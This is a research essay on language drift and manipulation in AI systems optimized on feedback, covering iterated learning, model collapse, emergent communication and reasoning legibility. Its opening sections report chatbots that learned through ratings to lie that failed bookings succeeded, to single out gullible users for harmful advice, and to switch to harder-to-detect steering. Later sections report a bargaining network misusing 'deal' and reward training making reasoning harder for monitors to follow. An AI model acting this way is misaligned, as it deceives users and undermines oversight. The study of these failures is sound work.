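*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on ratings produces manipulation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. A second language model played the chatbot's users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations had about 128,000 different openings and covered therapy, bookings, advice about risky choices and political questions.

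The booking conversations come closest to the case of "complete". A user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error, and over training it learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds across the four kinds of conversation. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

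In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating the others properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

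Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Another approach used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

In the booking result, the chatbot's use of a word changed but the users' meaning did not. Before training, the chatbot reported success mainly when a booking had gone through, but afterwards it often did so when the booking had failed. These false reports could earn good ratings only from users who took them literally. Ratings rose because users believed something false, so the study does not test whether a system can change a person's own standard for a word.

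The model also faced no consequences for lying, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and the simulated users did not learn from one conversation to the next to distrust a confirmation. Real travellers would discover the lie at the airport. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the receivers stayed credulous, so the report kept its value to the sender. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the lack of real users, but they point to a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding answers. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators' ratings to be harder to exploit than users' ratings, since a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it.

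### Benefit without aim

The main objection to calling any of this manipulation is that a system can benefit from drift without aiming at it. Some of the booking chatbot's replies happened to claim success and received better ratings, so training made such claims more common. This could happen without the chatbot representing what users mean by "booked" or having any goal concerning their beliefs. Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive doesn't require a goal either. Under that definition, an incentive to influence a person exists when every optimal way of acting under a given objective would influence them, which is a fact about the objective and not about what a trained system is trying to do.

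Selection can even affect who the users are. Yao argues that people tend to leave when a system's replies don't suit them, while those who stay keep shaping it with their feedback. If everyone who disliked hundred-word summaries stopped using the administrator's chatbot, a larger share of its "brief" summaries would win approval, even though no user's standard had changed. A study that looked only at people still using the chatbot could mistake this rise for drift.

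The best evidence for intent in Williams and colleagues' study comes from a version of the therapy chatbot that wrote out its reasoning before replying. With susceptible users, this reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate them, supposedly for their own good, and in rare cases it included openly harmful motives. This would be strategic manipulation if the reasoning accurately described how the chatbot chose its replies, but written reasoning doesn't always do that. In this study, it reliably justified whatever training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and draw no firm conclusion about intent. The targeting of the 2% is also ambiguous, because a learned response to signs of gullibility would produce it without any plan.

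Stronger evidence would come from changing the system's incentives after training has stopped. Suppose a chatbot has learned to stretch the meaning of "brief" with users who return every week. Researchers could tell it that a different person will judge each summary, so it no longer benefits from shifting anyone's standard. If the stretching is a habit selected by reward, it should continue as long as the other cues stay the same, whereas a system that was aiming to change the standard should stop without retraining. Researchers could also give the chatbot a new way to change the standard, such as permission to edit the guide that tells raters what "brief" means. If it loosened that definition, though training had never rewarded such an edit, the change would be hard to explain as a habit. The move from lying about bookings to discouraging them doesn't pass this test, because it emerged during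 further training, when reward could select the new tactic as it had the old one.

If a system accepted poor ratings now in exchange for a more lenient judge later, that would also be evidence of intent, unless training had rewarded the whole sequence. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but the process was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond what one or two steps had produced.

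## Experiments in which each learner learns from the last

A word's meaning can change even when nobody gains from the change. Suppose the administrator leaves, and her replacement works out what the office means by "brief" from a few old summaries. The next person then learns from the replacement's summaries. Each newcomer has only a handful of examples and fills the gaps with their own expectations, so the meaning can shift a little at each handover. This process, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output, is called iterated learning. A chatbot can also be one of the learners. It picks up a usage from earlier messages, and its summaries then serve as examples for the people who read them, or as training text for a later model.

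### Where a chain ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens to a language as it passes down such a chain. Each of their learners starts with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives to each reading h of a word before seeing any examples. The prior is a way of writing down inductive bias, since a reading with a low prior needs more evidence before the learner adopts it. An example d turns the prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

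P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

Here P(d | h) is the chance that someone with reading h would produce example d, and P(d) is the average of P(d | h) over all readings, weighted by the prior. In the simplest case, the learner picks a reading at random according to the posterior probabilities, a step called sampling, and uses it to produce an example for the next learner.

A chain of such learners converges to the prior. After enough handovers, the chance that a learner holds a given reading equals that reading's prior probability, whatever the first learner thought. To see why, suppose that at some point in the chain a learner's chance of holding each reading already equals the prior. Its examples then appear with probability P(d), so the next learner's chance of holding reading h is

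Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible examples. The P(d) cancels, and the chances of all the examples that a reading could produce add up to 1. A chain that reaches the prior therefore stays there. It also gets there from any starting point, provided that the examples leave some way of moving between the readings. The first learner's evidence enters the chain only once, while the prior acts at every handover. Giving each learner more examples slows the convergence but does not change where it ends.

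The outcome is different if each learner picks the most likely reading instead of sampling. Suppose a word has two readings, half of all examples fit both equally well, and one in ten of the rest is misleading. If every learner leans towards the first reading by only 51 to 49, a chain of samplers ends with 51% of learners holding it. Griffiths and Kalish's formula for learners who pick the most likely reading gives 92%, because these learners always choose their favourite when an example fits both readings. A lean of 80 to 20 also gives 92%. Once the lean passes 90 to 10, no single example can outweigh it, and every learner after the first adopts the favourite. For these learners, the result depends on which reading they prefer and how clear the examples are, and hardly at all on how strongly they prefer it.

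### A person and an AI taking turns

Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners share one prior, which a person and a language model may not. An example with invented numbers shows how different priors could affect the meaning of "brief". The strict reading is a summary of under 60 words, and the loose reading is one of 60 to 150 words. The person's prior for the strict reading is 0.8 and the AI's is 0.3. They take turns seeing one summary that the other has offered as "brief", sampling a reading, and producing a summary in return. A summary fits its producer's reading 90% of the time.

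By Bayes' rule, a short example raises the person's probability for the strict reading to 0.97 and a long one lowers it to 0.31. For the AI, the figures are 0.79 and 0.05. If the other side held the strict reading with probability p, the chance of the strict reading after the next turn is therefore about

- 0.12 + 0.60p if the AI is learning, and
- 0.37 + 0.53p if the person is.

| | After the AI's turn | After the person's turn |
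|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.80 |
| First exchange | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Second exchange | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Third exchange | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Eventually | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The person starts with the strict reading 80% of the time and settles at 64%. The AI settles well above the 30% it would reach alone, so neither side ends at its own prior.

These numbers also show a small drift in the AI's favour. On its first turn, the AI has a 75% chance of adopting the reading the person just used. Once the chain has settled, that chance is 78%, so a test of whether the two understand each other would show a slight improvement. Over the same period, the AI's chance of using the strict reading, which was the person's usual one, falls from 60% to 51%. The two agree more often because the person has moved towards the AI, with no reward involved.

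If the AI takes many turns for each turn the person takes, for instance by learning from its own stored summaries, the strict reading approaches 0.30 after the AI's turns and 0.53 after the person's. Communicating more clearly, with two examples per turn instead of one, does not restore the original usage either. The figures settle at 0.53 after the AI's turns and 0.59 after the person's, so the two sides are closer together, but at a point between their priors.

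If both sides picked the most likely reading, they would copy the example they saw, and accumulated errors would cause the frequency of the strict reading to settle at 50%. A strong enough bias on one side would change this abruptly. An AI with a prior of 0.05 for the strict reading would choose the loose one whatever it saw, and the person, copying it, would hold the strict reading only 10% of the time.

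The person in the illustration is more easily influenced than most people. She relearns the word "brief" on every turn from one or two examples, and she treats the AI's summary as evidence of what the word means. A real administrator remembers last month's summaries and may decide that the AI has made a mistake.

### When some learners are more stubborn than others

The settled figures of 0.51 and 0.64 average 0.57, slightly above the 0.55 average of the two priors. The person's prior is further from an even split than the AI's, so examples sway her less and she has more influence on where the chain settles. The AI would have more influence if its prior were the one further from an even split. If its prior for the strict reading were 0.05, and both sides sampled, the chain would settle at 0.15 after the AI's turns and 0.46 after the person's. Those figures average 0.30, well below the 0.43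 average of the priors.

In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of people learning whether to apply a grammatical rule. Each simulated learner saw ten sentences and produced ten for the next. In a chain of learners with a weak bias towards the rule, 67% of sentences ended up following it, compared with 9% in a chain of learners with a strong bias against it. A chain with equal numbers of both ended at 27%, although the average bias was 38%, because the weakly biased learners moved most of the way to the others' usage. In another run, 95% of the learners had no bias and 5% had a very strong bias towards the rule, which brought the whole chain close to 80%.

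A learner who ignores others can also have more influence on the outcome. Navarro and colleagues simulated jurors who each saw the previous juror's vote. Half ignored it and leaned 60 to 40 towards the defendant, while the other half trusted it heavily and leaned 60 to 40 towards the plaintiff. In the long run, only 43% of votes went to the plaintiff, close to the 40% that the jurors who ignored the previous vote would have produced alone. Similarly, in the button game, the partner who learns more slowly has more influence on the final code. A finished model that interprets "brief" the same way for every user resembles the jurors who ignored the previous vote.

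The theory's predictions change again when learners hear a word from many speakers, as most people do. In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) let each learner hear three utterances that could come from three different people. Learners gave one of two grammars a prior probability of 0.6. When both grammars started out equally common, the favored one spread to 98% of the population, rather than the 60% that would match the prior. But when its initial share was below about 45%, the other grammar took over, even though every learner was biased against it. If the same held for "brief", and most of the texts that newcomers saw described as "brief" came from chatbots, the chatbots' usage could take over even among people who would have preferred the strict reading.

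That conclusion depends on how people handle mixed evidence. Smith's learners must choose one grammar for everything they hear, and he suggests that learners who allowed for differences between speakers might behave differently. Yildirim and colleagues' viewers at least partly allowed for these differences. Someone who keeps track of what the chatbot means by "brief" separately from what other people mean by it would pass on less of the chatbot's meaning.

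### Chains of people

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran the process with human volunteers and invented languages. The first participant learned words for 27 meanings, each a random string of syllables that gave no clue to its meaning. The next participant learned the words as the first had reproduced them, mistakes included, and this continued for ten generations.

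The languages became easier to learn, partly because they lost most of their words. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that the number of distinct words fell from 27 to between two and five. Participants had come to use one word for many meanings, which made the language nearly useless for telling things apart.

In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues removed any word that stood for more than one meaning before passing the language on. By the tenth generation, the languages had an average of 0.59 distinct words per meaning, or about 16 words for the 27 meanings, compared with 0.14, or about four words, in the first experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.17 to 0.74, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The experimenters did this filtering, and the participants did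 not have to make themselves understood to anyone.

In 2015, Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith added a requirement that participants communicate. As Guo, Wu and Yiu recount in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), chains without this requirement again produced languages in which words covered too many meanings, while chains with it produced compositional languages. Such languages build expressions from reusable parts, as English does with "blue square" and "red square".

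The need to communicate therefore keeps words distinct but, as in the button game, does not stop their meanings from changing. Participants in these experiments also had no reason to care about the original words, which were nonsense.

### Chains of language models

In 2024, several groups ran these chain experiments with language models instead of people. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the figures may not hold for current models.

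In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used the convergence result to estimate the priors of OpenAI's GPT-4. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. If the model behaves roughly like a Bayesian sampler, its answers after enough rounds are draws from its prior, regardless of the starting age. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds and did the same for coin flips, cake baking times, film earnings and other quantities.

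GPT-4's priors looked much like those that earlier chain experiments had found in people. After repeated rounds of coin flips, for example, both people's and GPT-4's estimates of the chance of heads drifted towards 0 or 1. For coins and causal judgments, the comparison was by eye, because the human results were available only as charts. The similarity matters for drift because, if people and models share a prior, a chain that mixes them ends up where a chain of either alone would.

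Zhu and Griffiths's lifespan task could easily be adapted to words such as "brief", which they did not test. A researcher could tell the model that someone had called a summary of a certain length brief, ask for the longest summary that person would call brief, pick a new length at random below the answer, and repeat. Running the same chain with people would show how far the model's prior is from people's, a distance for which the alternating illustration used a made-up value.

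Ren and colleagues gave the connection a formal basis the same year. According to Guo and colleagues, Ren's group proved that if a model's learning from its prompt approximates Bayesian inference, a chain of such models strengthens its initial biases with each generation. A bias too slight to notice in one answer could therefore become obvious after ten generations.

The study closest to ordinary chatbot use is Perez, Kovač and colleagues' *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). A model received a human-written text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The next copy of the model received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 generations. The researchers scored each version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, then checked how well a text's initial score predicted its final one. If the initial score made no difference,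 the chain had a strong attractor, meaning that texts approached the same value wherever they began.

Scores later in a chain often differed significantly from those after a single step, so testing one answer at a time would have missed the change. Looser instructions gave stronger attractors, and toxicity had stronger attractors than length. The weaker attractors for length are mildly reassuring for a word like "brief", although none of the instructions asked for a particular length. The experiment kept the wording of the instruction constant and gave every copy of the model the same weights, so the text drifted while the models' understanding of "rephrase" stayed fixed.

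In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) studied something closer to word meaning by repeating the invented-language experiments with Meta's Llama 3 model. The 27 meanings were combinations of shape, colour and number, and the starting words were again random syllables. Two copies of the model learned words for 15 of the meanings from examples in their prompts. They then played a reference game with five items to choose from, taking turns as speaker. Finally, they produced words for all 27 meanings, and the next generation learned from some of these. The study ran six chains of eight generations.

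The languages quickly became easier for the models to learn, much as they had for people. But later generations did no better at the game, and their words became longer and more ambiguous. The share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%, a drop that was barely statistically significant with six chains. The languages were already ambiguous before the chains began. In the most structured language of the first generation, "ginupitite" meant three of the second shape, whether they were orange, green or blue.

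In human experiments, words usually get shorter with use. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models' words grew longer because a model with the whole vocabulary in its prompt doesn't need to save on memory. The growth fits the worry that a model's habits might shift the meaning of "brief" towards longer text, but a long nonsense word is not the same as a long summary. The experiment's design also selected for structure, because each generation inherited only the more structured of the two models' vocabularies.

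*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) discusses chains of simpler neural networks that learned quantifiers, words such as "many" and "few", for 300 generations. The chains magnified a bias towards monotone meanings. "Many" is monotone because if many people ride a heavy bike to work, then many people ride a bike to work. "An even number of" is not monotone, since adding one more cyclist can make it false. "Brief" behaves in a similar way. If a sixty-word summary is brief, a forty-word summary of the same paper should be too. A bias of this kind would preserve that pattern but still let the cut-off move from sixty words to a hundred.

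### When each model trains on the last one's text

In most of these language-model experiments, the models learned from their prompts while their weights stayed fixed. Retraining creates a slower chain, because a new model trained partly on an older model's text inherits that model's usage. Many rounds of retraining this way can lead to model collapse, where each generation's output is less varied than the last. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes work by Shumailov and colleagues in which rare outputs vanished first and the models converged on the most probable ones.

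Translation shows how this could change what a word refers to. French has masculine and feminine words for "president", and Vanmassenhove's earlier research found that translation systems used the masculine far more often than the feminine. Under repeated training, the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared. Someone using such a system to translate a sentence about women presidents would get fluent French with the wrong word.

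Guo and colleagues tested how this loss develops over ten generations in two models with about seven billion parameters each, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, which then wrote the next 50,000. Starting from the same model each time matches the theory, in which each new learner has the same prior.

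Some changes went in one direction. In the LLaMA-2 chain, the share of regular verb forms in English rose from 62% to 87%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" remained until the tenth. Clefts, rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns.

Compositionality, measured by how far sentences with similar meanings also had similar structures, followed a different pattern. It started at 0.41, rose to 0.47 in the third generation, and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. To test whether the rise came from the model making irregular human text more regular, the researchers repeated the experiment with artificial text that was completely regular from the start. The score still rose slightly before falling.

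Guo and colleagues point out that the steady amplification Ren and colleagues proved does not predict this rise and fall. They attribute the difference to retraining, which can reorganise a model's language in ways that learning from a prompt cannot. Their other results closely resemble steady amplification, though, and a bias could strengthen throughout while one of its effects rose and then fell. So the finding narrows Ren and colleagues' claim without overturning it. It also shows that a short experiment can mislead, since anyone who had stopped after three generations would have reported that training on a model's own text made its language more systematic, with a score above the 0.43 average for human writing.

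The researchers also tried discarding 30% of the passages in each generation. Compositionality still ended at 0.33 when they discarded passages at random, but it ended at 0.48 when a larger model kept the passages that did best on tests of whether a reader could recover their content. This agrees with the human experiments, where a need to be understood preserved structure. But even with the better filter, the share of regular verbs rose from 62% to 71%, so the language kept changing, though more slowly. The passages were also chosen by a language model, and text that suits it may not suit people. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) similarly argues that in model collapse generally, text gradually comes to fit the preferences of models rather than people.

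Collapse is most likely when models learn only from other models. Adding human text to each generation or using seeded iterated learning can slow it.

### Chains in which nobody objects

In nearly all of these experiments, no person corrects the learners with feedback such as "that's too long". In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), for example, a text passes through a series of AI agents under one unchanging instruction. People judge only the final text, and the agents never receive those judgments. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) raises a related problem with earlier chains of language models, which tracked changes in text, cooperation or invented languages but did not measure, against known rules, how well the models passed on task knowledge. Without some outside standard, a researcher can see that a message has changed but not whether the change was a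 mistake.

Few of the chains use evaluative words either. Nobody needs the nonsense syllables in these experiments to keep their meaning, and no client is relying on the forecasts of a man's lifespan. The administrator, unlike the participants, has a reason to resist a new sense of "brief" because she has a use in mind for the summary.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes chains in which people and AI agents divide the planning, writing, reviewing and revising of a story, taking it from a draft through two revisions. A human reviewer can tell an AI writer what is wrong. But the study is about how creative and varied the stories are, and it does not track the meaning of the reviewers' words.

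An experiment on "brief" could alternate people and AI in the same way and allow corrections in only half of the chains. Going by the invented figures, if the person never learned from the AI and kept to the strict reading 80% of the time, the AI would settle at 60% with one example per turn, 69% with two, and 80% with enough examples. When the person learns as well, the second example raises the AI's figure only from 51% to 53% and lowers the person's from 64% to 59%, so most of the extra agreement comes from the person moving toward the AI.

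## Experiments that train machines to talk to each other

A language can change without any reward as it passes along a chain of learners. Other experiments give two machines a shared task, score the result and use the score to train how they talk. In an early study of bargaining, *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided up books, hats and balls, each with private values for the items. They trained neural networks to imitate these dialogues, then rewarded one network for the points it won in practice against another. When both networks learned, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers kept one fixed as a stand-in for a human bargainer.

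Freezing the partner kept the English fluent, but the use of some words still changed. The version that bargained hardest, which also simulated how the conversation might continue before it replied, often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human dialogues such openings usually came at the end, and partners rarely went on bargaining after them. So the network used the words for their effect on the listener rather than to accept an offer. Because the two sides' interests conflict, this is closer to drift in the AI's favour than anything in the button game. Human partners found the habit frustrating. They also reached a deal with this network in only 57.2% of dialogues, against 94.4% for the frozen imitation, but the researchers attribute this to its stubborn bargaining in general, so the gap does not show how much misusing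 "deal" contributed.

### Translating through English

To measure drift, researchers need to know what the correct message would have been. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, solved this with a translation game. One network reads a French picture caption and writes a message in English. A second network sees only that message and writes the caption in German. Both had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. During the game, the first network's reward rises with the probability the second assigns to the correct German caption, while the second trains directly on that caption. Nothing in the game rewards good English. The researchers used human English captions for the same pictures only to check how far the messages had drifted.

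They scored both languages with BLEU, a standard measure of machine translation. BLEU counts how many of the translation's words and word sequences also appear in a professional human translation, and penalises translations that are too short (Papineni, 2002). Single-word matches indicate whether the translation conveys the content, and longer matches indicate fluency. Scores here run from 0 to 100.

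| | BLEU for the English message | BLEU for the final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both networks learn | 12.38 | 24.51 |

When both networks learned, the German score rose by about 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. The training would have looked successful from the German score alone. When only the second network learned, the German score rose by 6 points with no change to the English. Drift therefore accompanied only the last 2 points or so, and the German score varied by about 1.5 points between training runs. When Lee and colleagues added constraints that kept the messages closer to English, the German score rose further, so the drift was not necessary for success.

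BLEU can fall because of lost grammar, changed meaning or harmless paraphrase, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the intended message "2 elephants and 1 lion". "Democracy is a political system" is fluent but shares no words with it, so it would score 0. "A pair of elephants and a large feline" has roughly the right meaning, but it would also score badly because only two of its eight words match.

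The messages show that much of the loss was structural. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" several more times. The message left out the word "man", yet the second network still produced a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt. In a separate test on transcripts of talks, the unconstrained network reproduced far fewer of the small grammatical words in the human English than a version also rewarded for plausible English. It kept 22% of the uses of "to", against 55% for the other version, but almost the same share of nouns (38% against 39%). It also used a wider vocabulary than before the game but fewer different words in each sentence, because it repeated itself. Lee and colleagues suggest that very common words do little to distinguish one caption from another,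 so the network could drop them with little loss of reward.

There was also a clear case of semantic drift, in which one trained network used "punk" for "child". It wrote of "a punk sitting" on something, and its partner correctly translated this as a child sitting on a rock. The network used "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human English contained "child". No training text had connected the two words, so the two networks must have acquired the meaning during the game. "Punk" is no better a word for children than "child", so this resembles the swapped buttons, where any code works equally well once both players share it.

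The experiment provides less evidence about length, the property that matters for "brief". Without a limit, the first network made its messages longer and longer by repeating words, since its reward did not explicitly discourage this. The researchers capped each message at the length of the French sentence because long, repetitive messages would have made the BLEU scores hard to interpret.

### Messages that are fluent and true

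Lazaridou and colleagues measured the three kinds of drift separately in their two-picture game. For structural drift, they calculated the probability that a language model trained on ordinary text assigned to each message. For semantic drift, they used a model that was also given the target picture, so that a fluent description of the wrong thing would score badly. For pragmatic drift, they compared how often the speaker's trained partner chose the right picture with how often people did.

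The table gives their results for pairs of similar pictures. The first two columns are average log-probabilities, where a number further below zero means a less probable message.

| Speaker | Fluency | Fit to the picture | Success with trained partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns only from captions | −8.63 | −7.72 | 77% | 78% |
| Learns from captions, then reward changes all its language | −442.00 | −279.55 | 82% | 62% |
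| Reward only changes which of its captions it sends | −10.18 | −8.79 | 92% | 81% |
| Invents its own code from reward alone | – | – | 98% | 50% |

The invented code worked best with the speaker's partner, but people who were given it did no better than a coin toss. This speaker had 100 symbols and no knowledge of English, so its language had no original meanings to drift from. Its code shows what reward alone produces when nothing ties the symbols to human usage. The speaker in the second row started from English, and reward training raised its partner's success by 5 points while lowering people's by 16.

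These measures overlap. The messages in the second row score very low for fit with the picture, but the model that scores fit also penalizes ungrammatical English, so a string like "camping camping" does badly on both fit and grammar. An average can also hide a change in one word. The speaker in the third row used "tree" for the ground, yet it scored only a little below the caption-trained speaker for fit, and people understood it slightly better overall. If an AI system had changed only its use of "brief", a measure averaged over all its language would probably miss the change too.

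Lazaridou and colleagues then removed structural and semantic drift by design. The speaker could send only captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. They trained three versions, each allowing reward to change more of the system:

| What reward could change | Success with trained partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Which caption the speaker picks | 88% | 92% |
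| That, and how the speaker processes pictures | 92% | 90% |
| Those, and how the listener processes pictures | 96% | 88% |

People understood the speaker better than its partner did when it had the least freedom to adapt, but worse when it had the most. The 4-point fall in people's success is small, just under two standard errors if each figure rests on 400 human choices, as in the main comparison. The stronger evidence is that the partner's success and people's moved in opposite directions at both steps, taking the partner from 4 points behind people to 8 points ahead.

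The caption "Mike has a hat" comes from this experiment. It passes a fluency check because a person wrote it, and a truth check because that check compares the message only with the target picture. Its only failure is that it doesn't distinguish the two pictures, since it is true of both, and this shows up only when somebody outside the speaker-listener pair takes the listener's place. Human listeners could have done better with a better caption, since they picked the right picture 97% of the time when a person who could see both pictures chose the caption.

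This could have happened without any change in the meaning of "hat", since the pair may have attached a private sense to the whole sentence. A coding agent's report could mislead the administrator in the same way. "The booking form passes its tests" may be true of both a finished form and a half-finished one with few tests. A second program trained alongside the agent might learn to tell the two cases apart from when and how the agent uses the sentence, but the administrator could not.

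Testing with people is expensive, so Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a listener on well-chosen human captions as a substitute, then froze it so that it could not adapt to any speaker. Its success rate predicted people's fairly well. For example, with the speaker whose grammar had collapsed, the listener scored 63% and people scored 62%.

### When "swordman" began to mean "spearman"

The new meaning of "punk" looked arbitrary in the translation game, but the strategy game that Jacob and colleagues used to test their theory offers evidence that reward can also make one new meaning more likely than another.

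In the game, called MiniRTS, a player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base. An instructor network gives orders in English and an executor network controls the units. Both first learned to imitate people from 76,045 human instructions, each paired with the actions that followed. The researchers then trained them together, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. The instructor could only choose among the 500 most common human instructions, so grammar could not decay and any drift had to be in how the two networks used the instructions.

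The instructor and executor won 30.3% of games against a set of scripted opponents before reward training and 65.7% after it. The trained executor won 48.4% when paired with the original instructor, which still imitated people. With three times as much training, the executor won 86.9% with its own instructor and 59.2% with the original one, so the gap grew from about 17 points to about 28.

The imitating instructor had never learned to win and presumably chose worse strategies, so part of that gap has nothing to do with words. Another executor, which had learned from several instructors at once and matched words to units more closely, saw its win rate fall nearly as much when it switched to the imitating instructor, from 76.5% to 60.7%. The jointly trained executor had drifted, but it still won more games with the imitating instructor than the original executor had (48.4% against 30.3%),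 so a person who cared only about winning would have chosen it.

Jacob and colleagues compared words with actions more directly by recording which unit the executor built when instructed to build a particular one. For each unit named, they calculated the probability that the executor would build a different unit, then added these probabilities across all the named units. The total was 2.98 for the jointly trained executor and 1.98 for the one with several instructors, where each named unit could contribute at most 1. Both executors had already been through reward training, so these totals do not show how many mismatches the executors had initially learned from the human examples.

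Some words changed more than others, and "swordman" drifted noticeably towards "spearman". Jacob and colleagues hypothesize that spearmen are slightly stronger overall. An executor that built spearmen by mistake when told to build swordmen would therefore win more often, and training would reinforce the mistake.

A small extension of the button game shows why this pressure is different. Consider all the moments when the instructor asks for swordmen, and suppose that building them leads to a win 50% of the time and building spearmen 52%. If the executor builds spearmen with probability q, the pair's chance of winning is

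0.50 + 0.02q.

The slope is 0.02 whatever q is, so training pushes the executor towards spearmen even if it starts out following the instruction almost every time. The difference in payoff between the two actions therefore creates the pressure for gradual change that the original button game lacked.

Whether the reward favors keeping or changing a word's meaning depends on when the instructor uses the word. In MiniRTS, a swordman does extra damage to enemy spearmen. If the instructor asked for swordmen only when facing spearmen, a listener that built the wrong unit would usually lose, so training on the reward would help preserve the word's meaning. A word is vulnerable to drift when following the speaker's requests works slightly worse, on average, than the action the listener could substitute. "Brief" would be vulnerable in this way if raters, on average, preferred the longer summary whenever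 the administrator asked for a brief one.

The new meaning of "swordman" also fits the definition of drift in the AI's favour, because the measured score (winning) goes up while success by the word's original meaning (building a swordman) goes down. The instructor and executor share the reward, so neither gains at the other's expense. But an instructor who wanted swordmen for a reason not reflected in the score would have trouble getting them.

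The evidence that reward steers the drift is weaker than the evidence that the drift occurs. It comes from one pair of words, and the game's damage rules do not obviously support the hypothesis. Swordmen and spearmen each hit one type of enemy especially hard and another weakly, and swordmen have the advantage when the two fight each other. Any overall advantage for spearmen must come from elsewhere in the game. Making swordmen stronger and repeating the training would be a good test. If the hypothesis is right, "spearman" should then move towards "swordman".

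### The language in which models reason

Those networks were small and played narrow games. The written reasoning of current language models is a related case on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model writes the reasoning and then uses it to produce the answer, so the same network is both sender and receiver, and one reward trains both roles. A person who reads the reasoning to check on the model is in the position of the human listener in the picture game.

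Sullivan and Koller measured drift by having other models guess the answer from part of the reasoning. They ran this test on 30 training runs, five with rewards and five with worked examples for each of three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the very start to nine-tenths of the way through. The guessing models did not see the question, so they had to rely on the reasoning.

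| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Problems solved after training on examples | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility of reward-trained reasoning, relative to example-trained | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, with accuracy matched | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

A negative legibility score means that reward training made the reasoning harder to follow. The scores combine the differences at all ten points, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size. Matching the models' accuracy made little difference. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the reward-trained models were harder to follow because they were worse at mathematics.

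Sullivan and Koller argue that drift comes from learning to do something new. The Qwen model could already solve many of the problems, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn new methods. If they are right, drift should be greatest on the difficult tasks where developers most need this kind of training. But the comparison involves only three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting ability.

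Some of the lost legibility is a matter of style. After reward training, Llama wrote in a repetitive pattern, stating that "the number of" one thing is 8 and "the number of" another is 3, while the version trained on examples wrote short, natural sentences. The words kept their ordinary meanings, but the guessing models had learned from human text, so the unusual pattern may have been harder for them to continue even when it was clear.

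In Sullivan and Koller's best example of a change in meaning, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30% discount. The reward-trained Llama model wrote that "the total cost of the dog" was $100, subtracted $30, and correctly gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. Here "the total cost of the dog" refers to the cost of the grooming. Gemma produced a similar oddity in a problem where Lily makes 50 friends and Amy makes 20 more than Lily. It correctly gave Amy 70, then wrote that Lily's total was 50 + 50 = 100, and added 20 to reach the correct combined total of 120.

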